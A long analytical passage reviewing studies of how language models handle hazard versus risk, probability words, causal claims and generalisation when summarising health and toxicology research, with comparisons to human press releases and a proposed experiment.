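Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, studied a different task, translating probability words into numbers. In March 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated patients' questions about ten words, such as "rare" and "common". They sent each model 800 prompts, varying how severe the medical condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

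In the first experiment, the models could answer in any form and often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of an answer without a number by about 4.6, and a severe condition by about 3.3.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to give a single probability. The table compares some of the results with the European Commission's definitions for side effects on drug labels and with the averages for human readers from an earlier meta-analysis by the same group, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*.

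| Word | European Commission | Human readers, average | Four models, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |
| Possible | No definition | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8%, 55.5% |
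| Probable | No definition | 69.9% | 69.5% | 63.0%, 75.0% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to lay readers than to the official definitions. In proportional terms, this is true for "rare", where the models' average was 42 times the official ceiling but a little under half the lay figure. It isn't true for every model and word, since Claude's 16.5% for "common" was much nearer to the official ceiling of 10% than to the lay average of 58.7%. The models' numbers also changed with the tone of the question or the severity of the condition in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word.

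A model that replaced "rare" with "about 4%" in a summary of a drug leaflet would exaggerate a risk at least fortyfold, but it would not confuse hazard with risk, because the leaflet was already about risk. "Possible" and "probable" are more relevant to hazard. The models Jackson and colleagues tested assigned these words probabilities of about 30% and 70%, while IARC uses "possibly" (Group 2B) and "probably" (Group 2A) to grade evidence and attaches no number to either. If models interpret the IARC terms the same way, they will turn an evidence grade into a probability. This remains a guess, because Jackson and colleagues asked about medical conditions, not carcinogens.

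The tone of a question still affects how cautiously newer models answer. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with questions from imagined patients who had an unruptured brain aneurysm. GPT-5.4 used 1.35 hedges per 100 words when the patient was afraid of treatment, and 1.03 when the patient was afraid of a rupture.

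### Exams and safe doses

Models can answer many toxicology questions correctly. In *ToxPipe*, Combs, Saddler and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 474 multiple-choice questions from the American Board of Toxicology's exams from 2000 to 2007. It scored 0.89 out of 1 on its own and 0.91 with access to toxicology databases and other tools. Combs and colleagues warn that the questions are old enough to have been in the model's training data, and that the multiple-choice format makes them easier.

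The model scored lower when it had to write its own answers. It averaged 0.78 on open questions about the effects of chemicals on humans and 0.56 on those about rats, although the rat score came from only 12 prompts. With the extra tools, the rat score fell to 0.37.

These open questions generally asked the model to list a chemical's toxic effects of a particular kind, such as chronic or developmental effects, in humans or rats. They therefore asked about hazards and did not require the model to consider how much of the chemical anyone takes in. Three model judges then checked whether each answer contained the points that experts had listed in advance. They did not deduct marks for additional claims, a limitation that Combs and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the expected point was that benzene can cause leukaemia, an answer that said so and added that most people who fill up their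 own cars will get leukaemia could still earn full marks.

*ToxReason* (2026) is a benchmark for explaining how chemicals cause harm. Models predict whether a chemical is toxic to the liver, heart or kidneys, and the scorers reduce each prediction to yes or no. A model judge then rates how biologically sound the explanation is. Here also, a model could do well on both parts without separating hazard from risk.

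In *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) present a case study of a full safety assessment, which required ChatGPT to deal with dose. They asked it for the permitted daily exposure to acetyl tributyl citrate, a plasticiser. The permitted daily exposure is the amount a person could take in every day for life without expected harm. An assessor derives it much like an acceptable daily intake, by dividing a starting dose from the critical toxicity study by several modifying factors.

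Bassan and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT, running first GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2, for the same daily limit and got different answers. With a short prompt, the limit came out at 5, 20, 100 or 300 mg a day. A prompt that spelled out the steps narrowed the range only to about 20 to 300 mg. When they gave the model a fixed set of documents and told it to use nothing else, the limits still varied, at roughly 14, 25 and 100 mg.

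The runs cited different studies and used different starting doses and modifying factors. The starting dose was usually 100 or 300 mg per kilogram of body weight, which changes the final limit by a factor of three. The limits from the short prompt differed by a factor of 60, so most of that spread must have come from later steps, presumably the modifying factors.

Toxicologists can legitimately disagree about which dose to start from. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) started from 100 mg per kilogram and set a tolerable intake of 1 mg per kilogram, or 60 mg a day for a 60 kg adult. Other assessors start from 300 mg per kilogram because they regard the mild effects at that dose as normal adaptation in the animals, not harm. Bassan and colleagues reasonably attribute part of the model's variability to such judgement calls, but a toxicologist who gave a client 5 mg one day and 300 mg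 the next would still need to explain the change.

The case study by Bassan and colleagues was not a benchmark, because they tried many prompts without comparing them systematically and noticed fabricated citations without counting them. Many of the researchers work for drug companies or toxicology consultancies, so they have an interest in concluding that toxicologists should stay in charge, but the results support that conclusion.

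The result matters for summaries even though a permitted daily exposure is a limit, not an estimate of risk. When a source text identifies a hazard but gives no safe amount, a model might supply one from memory, and that number could vary widely from run to run. Bassan and colleagues also found ChatGPT fast and useful at summarising toxicity studies, but did not measure whether its summaries preserved the type of claim.

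### Knowing the distinction and keeping it

A request for a summary usually doesn't mention hazard, as an exam question about hazard does. The model therefore has to preserve the type of claim without a reminder, while cutting most of the words that express it.

Consider a short source text about aspartame:

IARC has classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans (Group 2B). The classification identifies a hazard and does not estimate the risk at normal intakes. WHO accepts a daily intake of up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight.

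A summary can keep all of this in forty words, but one cut to ten might read "Aspartame may increase cancer risk, according to WHO's cancer agency."

Edits that each look reasonable can turn IARC's caution about the strength of the evidence into what most readers will take as a statement about their own chances of cancer. The first sentence contains the news, so the model cuts the other two. It then replaces the jargon "possibly carcinogenic" with the more familiar "may increase cancer risk", where "may" seems to preserve the caution of "possibly". A model could make all of these edits and still define "hazard" correctly if asked.

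Language models could add to the problem because they tend to produce probable wording, and "cancer risk" is a much more common phrase than "cancer hazard". This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

People can also know the difference between hazard and risk without using the terms consistently. Rivera‐González and colleagues call this difference the most commonly confused element of risk analysis, and the German experts whom Scheer and colleagues interviewed knew it but still used the terms ambiguously. Conversely, a model that failed the toxicology exam might still write a faithful summary by staying close to the wording of the source.

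### The missing experiment

A direct test needs source texts that differ only in the type of claim. Researchers could write a one-page report about an invented pesticide ("veltrazine" in the table), so that models have no training data about it, and then change a single sentence.

| Claim type | The sentence that changes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Veltrazine can cause kidney cancer in humans. |
| Risk | Of 1,000 farm workers who spray veltrazine for 20 years, about 4 will develop kidney cancer because of it. |
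| Association | Farm workers who spray veltrazine get kidney cancer more often than those who do not. |
| Causation | Some farm workers developed kidney cancer because they sprayed veltrazine. |
| Evidence grade | The evidence that veltrazine causes kidney cancer in humans is limited. |

The length, tone and background information would stay the same. If the hazard version then produced summaries about likely cancers, the researchers could not attribute this to the subject matter.

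Invented reports are tidier than real ones, so the experiment should include a second set, made up of real documents. Assessments of glyphosate are good candidates because IARC, the European Union and the US Environmental Protection Agency reached conflicting conclusions, as *Canadians' knowledge of cancer risk factors and belief in cancer myths* notes. For texts about risk, researchers could use EFSA's annual reviews, such as *The 2022 European Union report on pesticide residues in food*, which compare people's estimated intake of each residue with a safe level.

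Someone who knows toxicology would have to label these documents, because a keyword search would mislabel some. For instance, *High-Throughput Determination of 210 Pesticide Residues in Gherkins by QuEChERS* reports a chronic "hazard index" of 0.0042 for adults and 0.0051 for children. Despite its name, the index should be labeled as risk, because it compares the amount people take in with the acceptable amount.

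Each model would summarise every text at three lengths, say one sentence, 100 words and 300 words, and for three audiences, such as a toxicologist, a general reader and a worried parent. The worried parent is included because anxious wording changed the models' answers in the medical studies. With 40 invented pesticides and five claim types, a model would write 1,800 summaries, or 5,400 if each were run three times. The plasticiser study suggests that the repeats are worthwhile.

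Science writers should summarise a sample of the same texts under the same limits. Without that comparison, a high error rate would be hard to interpret, because people make such mistakes too. For example, Vanderbilt Health wrote in its announcement of the study of frequency words that "rare" meant "up to 4%" of people to the models. In the paper, 4.2% is an average of the models' estimates, not an upper limit.

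A set of human-written summaries may also already exist. SciencePod, a company that presents EFSA as a case study, says the agency's journal team decided to offer plain-language summaries of its scientific opinions, which can run to 100,000 words. Researchers would need to check that people wrote the summaries, since writers now use language models.

Scorers would then need separate rules for deciding what type of claim each summary makes. The experiment should also test readers' understanding, because a summary can mislead even when every word is correct. Each reader would see one text, either a source or a summary, without being told who or what wrote it. They would estimate how many of 1,000 exposed farm workers will get kidney cancer because of the pesticide, or answer "the text does not tell me". The second answer is correct for the hazard version, so the question avoids the main weakness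 of the seven-point scales in earlier experiments.

Some readers would give a number even after reading the source. In the experiment with IARC's press release on mobile phones, most people thought the text was a risk assessment whichever version they read, so only the increase in such answers from source to summary would count against the summary.

Finally, the researchers should ask each model, in a separate session, what type of claim every source text makes. If a model labels a text correctly but turns the hazard into a risk when it summarises, better toxicology training is unlikely to help. An instruction to preserve the type of claim might help, and the researchers could test this by adding it to half of the prompts. If the errors appear only in the one-sentence summaries, and the science writers make them just as often, the word limit is the most likely cause.

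## Association and causation in press releases and in model output

For more than a decade, researchers have counted how often press releases claim that one thing causes another when the study found only that the two occur together. This error is related to confusing hazard with risk, and the counts provide a human baseline for judging models. Tests of models are fewer and harder to interpret.

### Four codes for a claim

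*Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorts sentences from health press releases into four types. The examples in the table are adapted from that paper.

| Code | What the sentence asserts | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Two things go together | "associated with", "predictor", "at high risk of" | People who live at higher elevations have a greater risk of suicide. |
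| Conditional causal | One thing changes the other, with some doubt | "may increase", "might lead to" | Being overweight in middle age may increase the risk of some dementias. |
| Direct causal | One thing changes the other | "increases", "leads to", "can reduce" | Traffic noise increases the risk of stroke. |
| No claim | No relationship, or nothing the study itself found | None | Many people with rheumatoid arthritis do not get the recommended drugs. |

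Two people who coded the same 200 sentences agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). It helps that the codes depend only on wording, so coders don't need to know any medicine. The sentence about traffic noise, for example, is coded as direct causal whether or not noise causes strokes. To find exaggerations, the researchers compare the code for a press release with the code for the paper it describes.

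These codes would miss most cases of confusing hazard with risk. Yu and colleagues code "can" followed by a causal verb as direct causal, so a summary that changed "Processed meat can cause colorectal cancer" to "Eating processed meat raises your risk of colorectal cancer" would get the same score.

### What people do in press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, together with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Of the 182 press releases about correlational research, 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) made a stronger causal claim than the paper did.

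Sumner and colleagues used a seven-level scale, finer than Yu's. The two lowest levels are for texts that make no statement or report no relationship. At the other five, in their running example, drinking wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it or "increases" it. They counted any step up the scale as an exaggeration. The scale separates "can increase" from "increases", so it would register some slips from hazard towards risk, but the 33% figure combines these with every other step.

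Many of those steps were small. According to Yu and colleagues, the same team later merged "associated with", "linked to" and "might" into one level to focus on changes that matter more to readers, and the rate fell to 19%.

When a press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Sumner and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, since journalists might have read the papers and exaggerated the same findings independently. But other research shows that journalists rely heavily on press releases, so copying probably explains much of the correlation.

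The universities gained little extra coverage by exaggerating. Newspapers covered 57% of the press releases with overstated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They covered 69% of the press releases that included a caveat about causation and 51% of those that didn't, although few included one. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help draft the press releases and approve them.

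All these figures take the paper as the standard, but a paper can be too cautious. *Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (Augenstein, 2021), which proposes software for detecting exaggeration, gives an example about rock paper scissors. The abstract reported that a blind player's gesture was "predictive of" an imitative response from the sighted player. The press release said that players subconsciously copy each other, which makes a draw more likely. By the codes, this is an exaggeration. But only one player could see, so it is hard to think of a better explanation than copying, and the press officer may have been right. Sumner and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but they expect papers to overstate their findings more often, because the pressure to publish encourages scientists to claim as much as they can.

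Yu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale by training software to apply their four codes. They collected press releases from 2008 to 2020 and found 6,244 about papers whose conclusions were purely correlational. Of these, 1,391 (22%) made a direct causal claim. Under their strict rule, a press release whose headline used "may" did not count as exaggerated, whatever the next two sentences claimed, because the software checked those sentences only if the headline made no claim. The software made some mistakes, such as when a causal phrase described the background to the research rather than the finding, but it scored about 0.9 out of 1 on sentences that people had coded.

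University press releases exaggerated more often (25.3%) than those from journals (16.7%). The overall rate fell slightly after 2010, and Yu and colleagues do not know why.

### Headlines about nonsense

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave three language models a similar task. They gathered 1,000 abstracts, each reporting a correlation listed on Spurious Correlations, a website that collects statistical links with no plausible causal explanation. They asked the models to write a news headline for each abstract, then classified the headlines by hand using the same four codes.

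When prompted to write as a journalist at a major news outlet, GPT-4o mini produced causal headlines 35.4% of the time, compared with 28.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Carro and colleagues also prompted the models to write as a senior researcher for a university website, which they expected to make the models more careful. The rate fell to 30.1% for GPT-4o mini and 12.9% for Claude, but rose to 30.9% for Gemini.

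Carro and colleagues compare these rates with the 22% for human press releases and note that Claude's was lower, but the model rates and the press release figure measure different things.

| Texts | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 182 British university press releases (Sumner and colleagues) | Any step up a seven-level scale | 33% |
| The same press releases, recoded by the same team | A step up a scale that merges "associated", "linked" and "might" | 19% |
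| 6,244 press releases, mostly from universities and journals (Yu and colleagues) | A direct causal claim when the paper was purely correlational | 22% |
| 1,000 headlines per model, written as a journalist (Carro and colleagues) | A direct or conditional causal headline | 17.5% to 35.4% |

Carro and colleagues counted headlines with "might" as causal, while Yu and colleagues did not. Carro and colleagues also included some papers whose abstracts already used causal language, which Yu and colleagues had excluded. Both differences make the models look worse, so all three would probably have had lower rates of causal headlines under Yu's rules.

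The subject matter is also a problem, because the headlines that Carro and colleagues print as examples are plainly jokes. One is "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast". Another is a question to readers called Niko about whether their name might be affecting Mastercard's share price. A human journalist given the same abstract might well write a similar headline, and nobody would believe it. If the models were joking, the causal wording is weak evidence of how they would report a study of diet and cancer.

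The absurdity could also have had the opposite effect. A link between a first name and a share price is so obviously a coincidence that a model may use a phrase such as "curious connection", which counts as correlational. A plausible finding is less likely to prompt such wording, because the training data probably contain many sentences saying that the one thing causes the other. It is therefore unclear whether the experiment overestimates or underestimates the error in ordinary science news.

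Yu and colleagues have published their data, which makes a better comparison possible. Researchers could have models write headlines for the same 6,244 correlational papers, apply the same rule and compare the results with the human press releases paper by paper.

Some of the abstracts in the experiment included an explicit warning that correlation does not imply causation, but it made little difference. In the journalist's role, 85.7% of Claude's headlines were correlational when the abstract had the warning, 84.1% when it had neither the warning nor causal language, and 71.7% when it had causal language. The abstract's verbs seem to have affected Claude's headlines more than the warning did. GPT-4o mini wrote slightly more causal headlines for abstracts with the warning than for those with causal language.

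A second task suggests that a cautious headline, such as one that says "linked to", is poor evidence that a model has reasoned carefully about causation. Carro and colleagues gave the models lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was no more likely with a drug than without it, and asked how effective the drug was on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer was 0. GPT-4o mini averaged 75 and never answered 0 in 1,000 attempts. Claude averaged 43 and Gemini 34, so the model with the most cautious headlines was not the best at recognising a useless drug. The test was harsh, since the prompt forbade any explanation and labelled the middle of the scale "quite effective". People also tend to see effects in such data.

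### A year in a press office

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) publishes the journal *Science* and runs EurekAlert!, the website where Yu and colleagues got their press releases. The press team for the *Science* journals spent about a year, mostly in 2024, testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write the summaries the team sends to reporters. Abigail Eisenstadt, the writer who led the trial, describes it in two interviews, The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025) and Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*.

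The team chose up to two papers a week, about 64 in all, that one of its writers had already summarised. ChatGPT summarised each paper three times, with prompts that ranged from a simple request for a lay summary to the team's own template. The same writer then rated ChatGPT's summaries from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether they could go out with the rest of the press package. The average scores were between 2 and 3.

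One of the papers, in *Science Advances*, was about body mass index and psychiatric disorders. Its findings, which Eisenstadt describes as very correlational, included an association between a higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia. The association went away in adulthood. ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds".

That headline turns an association into a cause and a higher body mass index into obesity, which is a narrower category. Unlike the avocado toast example, it is believable. Eisenstadt points out that an editor who had not read the paper could not spot the mistake, and that checking the paper's methods would take more time than the summary saved.

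She also told The Last Word on Nothing that confusion between correlation and causation "did come up a few times", which doesn't establish how often it occurred. The writers knew which summaries were ChatGPT's, and they were judging a tool that might replace them. Eisenstadt defends the lack of blinding by arguing that only someone who knows the paper will notice what a summary has left out, such as the fact that the subjects were mice. This is a fair point, but the team could have blinded the comparison by asking writers who knew the paper to rate unlabelled summaries by colleagues and by ChatGPT.

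ChatGPT did better with review articles and commentaries. Eisenstadt attributes this to a person having already interpreted the science in them, so the model only has to transcribe the interpretation. This fits the previous experiment, in which Claude's headlines became more causal when the abstract's wording did. Models may handle claims best when the source text explains how to interpret the result.

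The trial is also old. Eisenstadt told Grammar Girl that the team barely changed its basic prompts all year, except to ask ChatGPT to stop calling studies "groundbreaking", and that it used no reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer.

### Medical hypotheses

No published study appears to have repeated the headline experiment with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in subject, but its task was different. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 17 statements such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the statements supported and six unsupported. For each statement, the model had to say whether the scientific literature contained evidence for it and, if so, supply up to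 three articles.

Most of the models accepted all 11 supported statements but rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones. Five of the eight models were right 12 times out of 17, just one more than a program that always answered yes. GPT-4o, the exception, missed nearly half of the supported statements.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It instructed the model to imagine being a researcher trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis, and to answer whether such evidence existed, not whether the hypothesis was true. A model could reasonably answer yes on the basis of one weak study in favour. There were also only six unsupported statements, so one lucky guess would change a model's score considerably.

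The models rarely cited a study of an association as proof of a cause. They cited 369 articles, of which only 103 existed. Of those, 67 supported the hypothesis, and seven of the other 36 reported only an association. Fabricated references were a far bigger problem, but they matter less when a model is summarising a paper it has been given. These results are weak evidence of whether it would preserve that paper's causal claim.

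### The air-pollution dispute

All of these researchers looked for causal claims that were too strong. A dispute over air pollution shows the danger of looking only for those.

*Causal reasoning about epidemiological associations in conversational AI* (Cox, 2023) presents a dialogue between the American risk analyst Tony Cox and ChatGPT about whether breathing PM2.5, fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, shortens lives. ChatGPT first called it "well-established" that PM2.5 increases the risk of death and added, without being asked, a remark in favour of reducing exposure. By the end of Cox's questioning, it called the causal link uncertain.

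Cox then built a tool that automates this kind of questioning. *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning* (Cox, 2023) demonstrates it on a study by Wu and colleagues of 68.5 million people enrolled in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Wu and colleagues had found that lowering PM2.5 by 10 micrograms per cubic metre reduced the risk of death by 6% to 7%, and called this strong evidence of a causal link "under a set of causal inference assumptions".

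Cox discussed the study's design with ChatGPT, along with the Bradford Hill considerations, a checklist epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. ChatGPT initially responded that the study provided "strong evidence" for its causal claims.

With the tool, the user divides the paper into six sections, and a script sends ChatGPT a series of prewritten prompts about them, saving the answers and pasting them into later prompts. The abstract comes last so that ChatGPT can apply all the earlier criticisms to it. By the end, ChatGPT recommended that the researchers describe their evidence as "suggestive" and tone down their advice on air quality standards.

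The prompts explain much of the change. One warns ChatGPT that the discussion section may contain "unwarranted or inadequately supported claims" and asks for a table of the caveats it needs. Another asks for a sceptical assessment of the abstract. None of the prompts Cox describes asks whether a claim is too weak. The review may even stop at the start if the abstract makes no causal claim, so a paper reporting that smoking is merely "linked to" lung cancer could pass without comment.

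The review also gave some generic advice. It suggested that Wu and colleagues consider propensity score matching, which compares people who were similarly likely to be exposed, although the five methods they had used already included some based on propensity scores.

The tool's funding has attracted as much attention as its method. Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* reports that the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, funds the tool. Critics say it may automate an old industry tactic of sowing doubt about pollutants, and so weaken public health protections. The Guardian's *How a new AI tool could amplify doubt in pollution science* (2025) reports that some health experts are alarmed. The article's opening, reprinted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Inside A Plan To Use AI To Amplify Doubts About The Dangers*,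 quotes emails in which Cox described the project to industry researchers as a way to weed "propaganda" out of epidemiology and do "critical thinking at scale".

Cox presents the tool as a way for authors to find gaps in their reasoning before they publish. The American Chemistry Council's *artificial intelligence technologies to develop a causal research assistant* describes the project's aim as separating what the data show from what the researchers assumed. That aim is legitimate, and the press-release studies show that overclaiming is common.

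One of Cox's other examples supports him. A short paper had attributed 12.7% of childhood asthma in the United States to gas stoves and said that known remedies would reduce it. Cox asked ChatGPT only how to improve the paper, including its treatment of causality. ChatGPT reasonably replied that the observational studies behind the estimate might not establish causation.

The evidence on fine particles (PM2.5) is much stronger than that. *Invisible exposure, visible harm*, a review of air pollution and heart disease, describes several independent kinds. Results are consistent across different populations, and the harm rises with exposure. Experiments on volunteers show immediate effects on blood vessels and clotting, and animal experiments support these findings. In several places, people lived longer or fewer died after pollution fell. The American Heart Association and the US Environmental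 Protection Agency have concluded that PM2.5 causes cardiovascular harm.

The review also notes that a reanalysis of coal bans in Ireland found clear falls in deaths from respiratory disease but weaker evidence of a fall in deaths from heart disease. *Applying Nonparametric Methods to Analyses of Short-Term Fine Particulate Matter Exposure* points out that few studies of air pollution have used formal methods of causal analysis. The study by Wu and colleagues did use them, which partly answers this objection.

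Cox's funding and emails don't prove that any particular caveat is wrong. A more serious objection is that his demonstration doesn't show the tool can distinguish well-supported causal claims from poorly supported ones. He could test this by running the script on studies of smoking and lung cancer. If ChatGPT recommended "suggestive evidence" for those too, the recommendation would reflect the prompts, not the research. The American Chemistry Council says a pilot study to formally evaluate the tool has begun.

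A summariser's job is also narrower than a reviewer's. Wu and colleagues claimed to have strong evidence, given the assumptions they stated. A summariser would overstate that claim by reporting proof and understate it by reporting a possible link. If the person who asked for the summary doubts the study, the summariser can report those doubts separately, without attributing them to Wu and colleagues.

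The error rates above do not include understatement. Yu and colleagues left out every paper with a causal conclusion, and Carro and colleagues used only spurious correlations. A model that wrote "linked to" in every headline would have had a perfect score in both studies, even if it would also write that smoking is only "linked to" lung cancer. This matters in practice because GPT models sometimes add their own qualifications when they rewrite scientific text. A fair test would include papers that establish a cause, and would count it as an error when a summary of one reports only a link.

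## Experiments on scope and certainty in machine summaries

Besides turning an association into a cause, a summary can distort a finding by applying it to more people than the researchers studied or by stating it more confidently than they did. Two studies have measured these changes in scope and certainty in thousands of machine-written texts, but neither checked whether the texts presented hazards as risks.

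### From the patients in a trial to everyone

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured changes in scope in 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from four leading medical journals and four journals that cover many sciences or psychology. The other 600 were of full articles about clinical studies.

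Coders looked for three ways of stating a result that extend it beyond the people in the study:

- A generic, or unquantified statement about a whole category. "Statins reduce heart attacks" does not say for how many patients.
- The present tense. "The drug reduced pain" describes one trial, while "the drug reduces pain" suggests that it will work again.
- Advice. "Patients on the diet had fewer heart attacks" becomes "doctors should recommend the diet".

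Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as generalised if it contained at least one of these. They used the source text as the standard and did not assess whether the broader claim was true. They reasoned that someone who asks only for a summary should get the claims in the source text.

The table shows how many texts out of 100 were generalised, for the medical abstracts and for the models' summaries of them. The simple prompt was only a request for a summary, and the accuracy prompt added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

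| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to generalise more. This holds for LLaMA and Claude, but ChatGPT-4.5 generalised less than GPT-4 Turbo. They also report that ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the abstracts and the Claude models did not. However, ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 generalised summaries, only one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two results fell on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and neither would pass the stricter threshold that Peters and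 Chin-Yee set in their methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced twice as many generalised summaries as there were generalised abstracts.

For the full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. Each article had a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists describe new research for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more generalised than the articles, while the specialists' were not. The odds ratio for generalisation, comparing the models with the specialists, was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

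This comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly and about 29 for DeepSeek, so the average describes neither well. Journal Watch is also a high standard, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that the models were "five times more likely" to oversimplify than human experts. Peters and Chin-Yee use almost the same wording in their abstract, but the figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. LLaMA 3.3 generalised in 89 of 100 summaries, compared with 20 of 100 abstracts, about 4.5 times as often.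 The odds are 89 to 11 and 20 to 80, so the odds ratio is about 32, and the study's regression estimates it at 39. When an outcome is this common, reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities greatly overstates the difference.

### What a change of tense can show

Some changes that counted as errors are slight. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". The present tense makes the claim a little broader, but it is still a claim about an association.

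A more serious change in the same study turned an association into a cause. An abstract reported that, for women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as an example of a move from past to present tense, because their scheme has no separate category for causal claims.

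In a third case, a trial had found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds the word "safe", which is not in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote. This summary would badly mislead a reader who wants to know about harm, while the one about surgery would hardly mislead them at all, but both are counted as generalised.

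For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee count the summaries that introduced a generalisation and break the changes down by type. The totals depend almost entirely on tense. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the total equals the number of changes from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's total is 41, the same as its number of tense changes, although it also has 51 changes to a generic statement.

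The definitions probably explain these odd figures. Generics are defined as present tense, so a summary can't add one to a text written wholly in the past tense without also changing the tense. A source that already stated a result in the present tense counted as generalised, so turning another of its claims into a generic did not affect the total. The headline score therefore mostly measures whether a text states any result in the present tense.

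That makes the score sensitive to the journal's style. Leading medical journals usually report results in the past tense, and only 20 of their 100 abstracts were generalised. Subtracting these from the figures for all 200 abstracts shows that 88 of the 100 abstracts from the other journals were generalised. When the four older models summarised those 100 abstracts with the simple prompt, each produced between 83 and 91 generalised summaries, close to the original 88. The study therefore detected nearly all of these models' overgeneralising in summaries of the medical abstracts, which were the only abstracts the newer models summarised.

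### How much a summary should interpret

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts the study's counts but disputes what they mean. He argues that the study measures how closely a summary follows the text, and cannot distinguish an unwarranted exaggeration from a reasonable inference. An abstract is short and cautious, and the discussion section of the same paper often goes much further. Readers expect a summary to do some interpreting, so it may be appropriate for a model to go beyond the abstract.

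His point about inference is good, and the sentence about bariatric surgery supports it. His view of abstracts is less well supported. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles from eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the weakest claim was in the discussion, not the abstract. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

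Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and a claim's strength is not the same as its breadth. But if he is right, a summary that follows an abstract perfectly can still overstate what the researchers thought they had shown. This matters because paywalls often prevent models from reading the full paper.

Peters told Live Science that generalising "can seem benign, or even helpful" until it changes what the research means. A summariser could satisfy both him and Grawitch by keeping the paper's claims separate from any interpretation. For example, "The trial lasted 26 weeks, so it provides little evidence about long-term safety" is a useful inference that isn't presented as a finding.

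Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same generalisations. He used only one article, the one by Peters and Chin-Yee, and calls the result anecdotal. The models in the original study are, however, several generations old.

### How people and models read generics

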